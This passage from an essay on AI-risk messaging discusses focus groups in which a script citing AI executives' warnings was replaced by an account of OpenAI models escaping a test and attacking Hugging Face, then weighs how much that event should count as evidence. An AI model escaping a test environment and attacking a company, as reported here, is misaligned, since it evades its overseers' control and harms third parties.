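The Engagious focus groups come closest to testing how people respond to warnings from AI executives. In July, conservative and liberal participants heard a script arguing that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the researchers replaced the executives' worries with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, many were horrified, and the new script was much more persuasive.

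This wasn't a controlled experiment. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, including an acknowledgement that the risks sounded like science fiction, and they don't report how many people took part. They were looking for messages that would build support for regulation, and they wrote the opposing script themselves. Even so, the participants reacted much as the likelihood ratio implies they should, giving more weight to an event that others could check than to the opinions of people with something to sell. They may have given the event too much weight, though. An attack on one company shows that AI agents can escape from a test and do damage, which makes a larger loss of control more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone.
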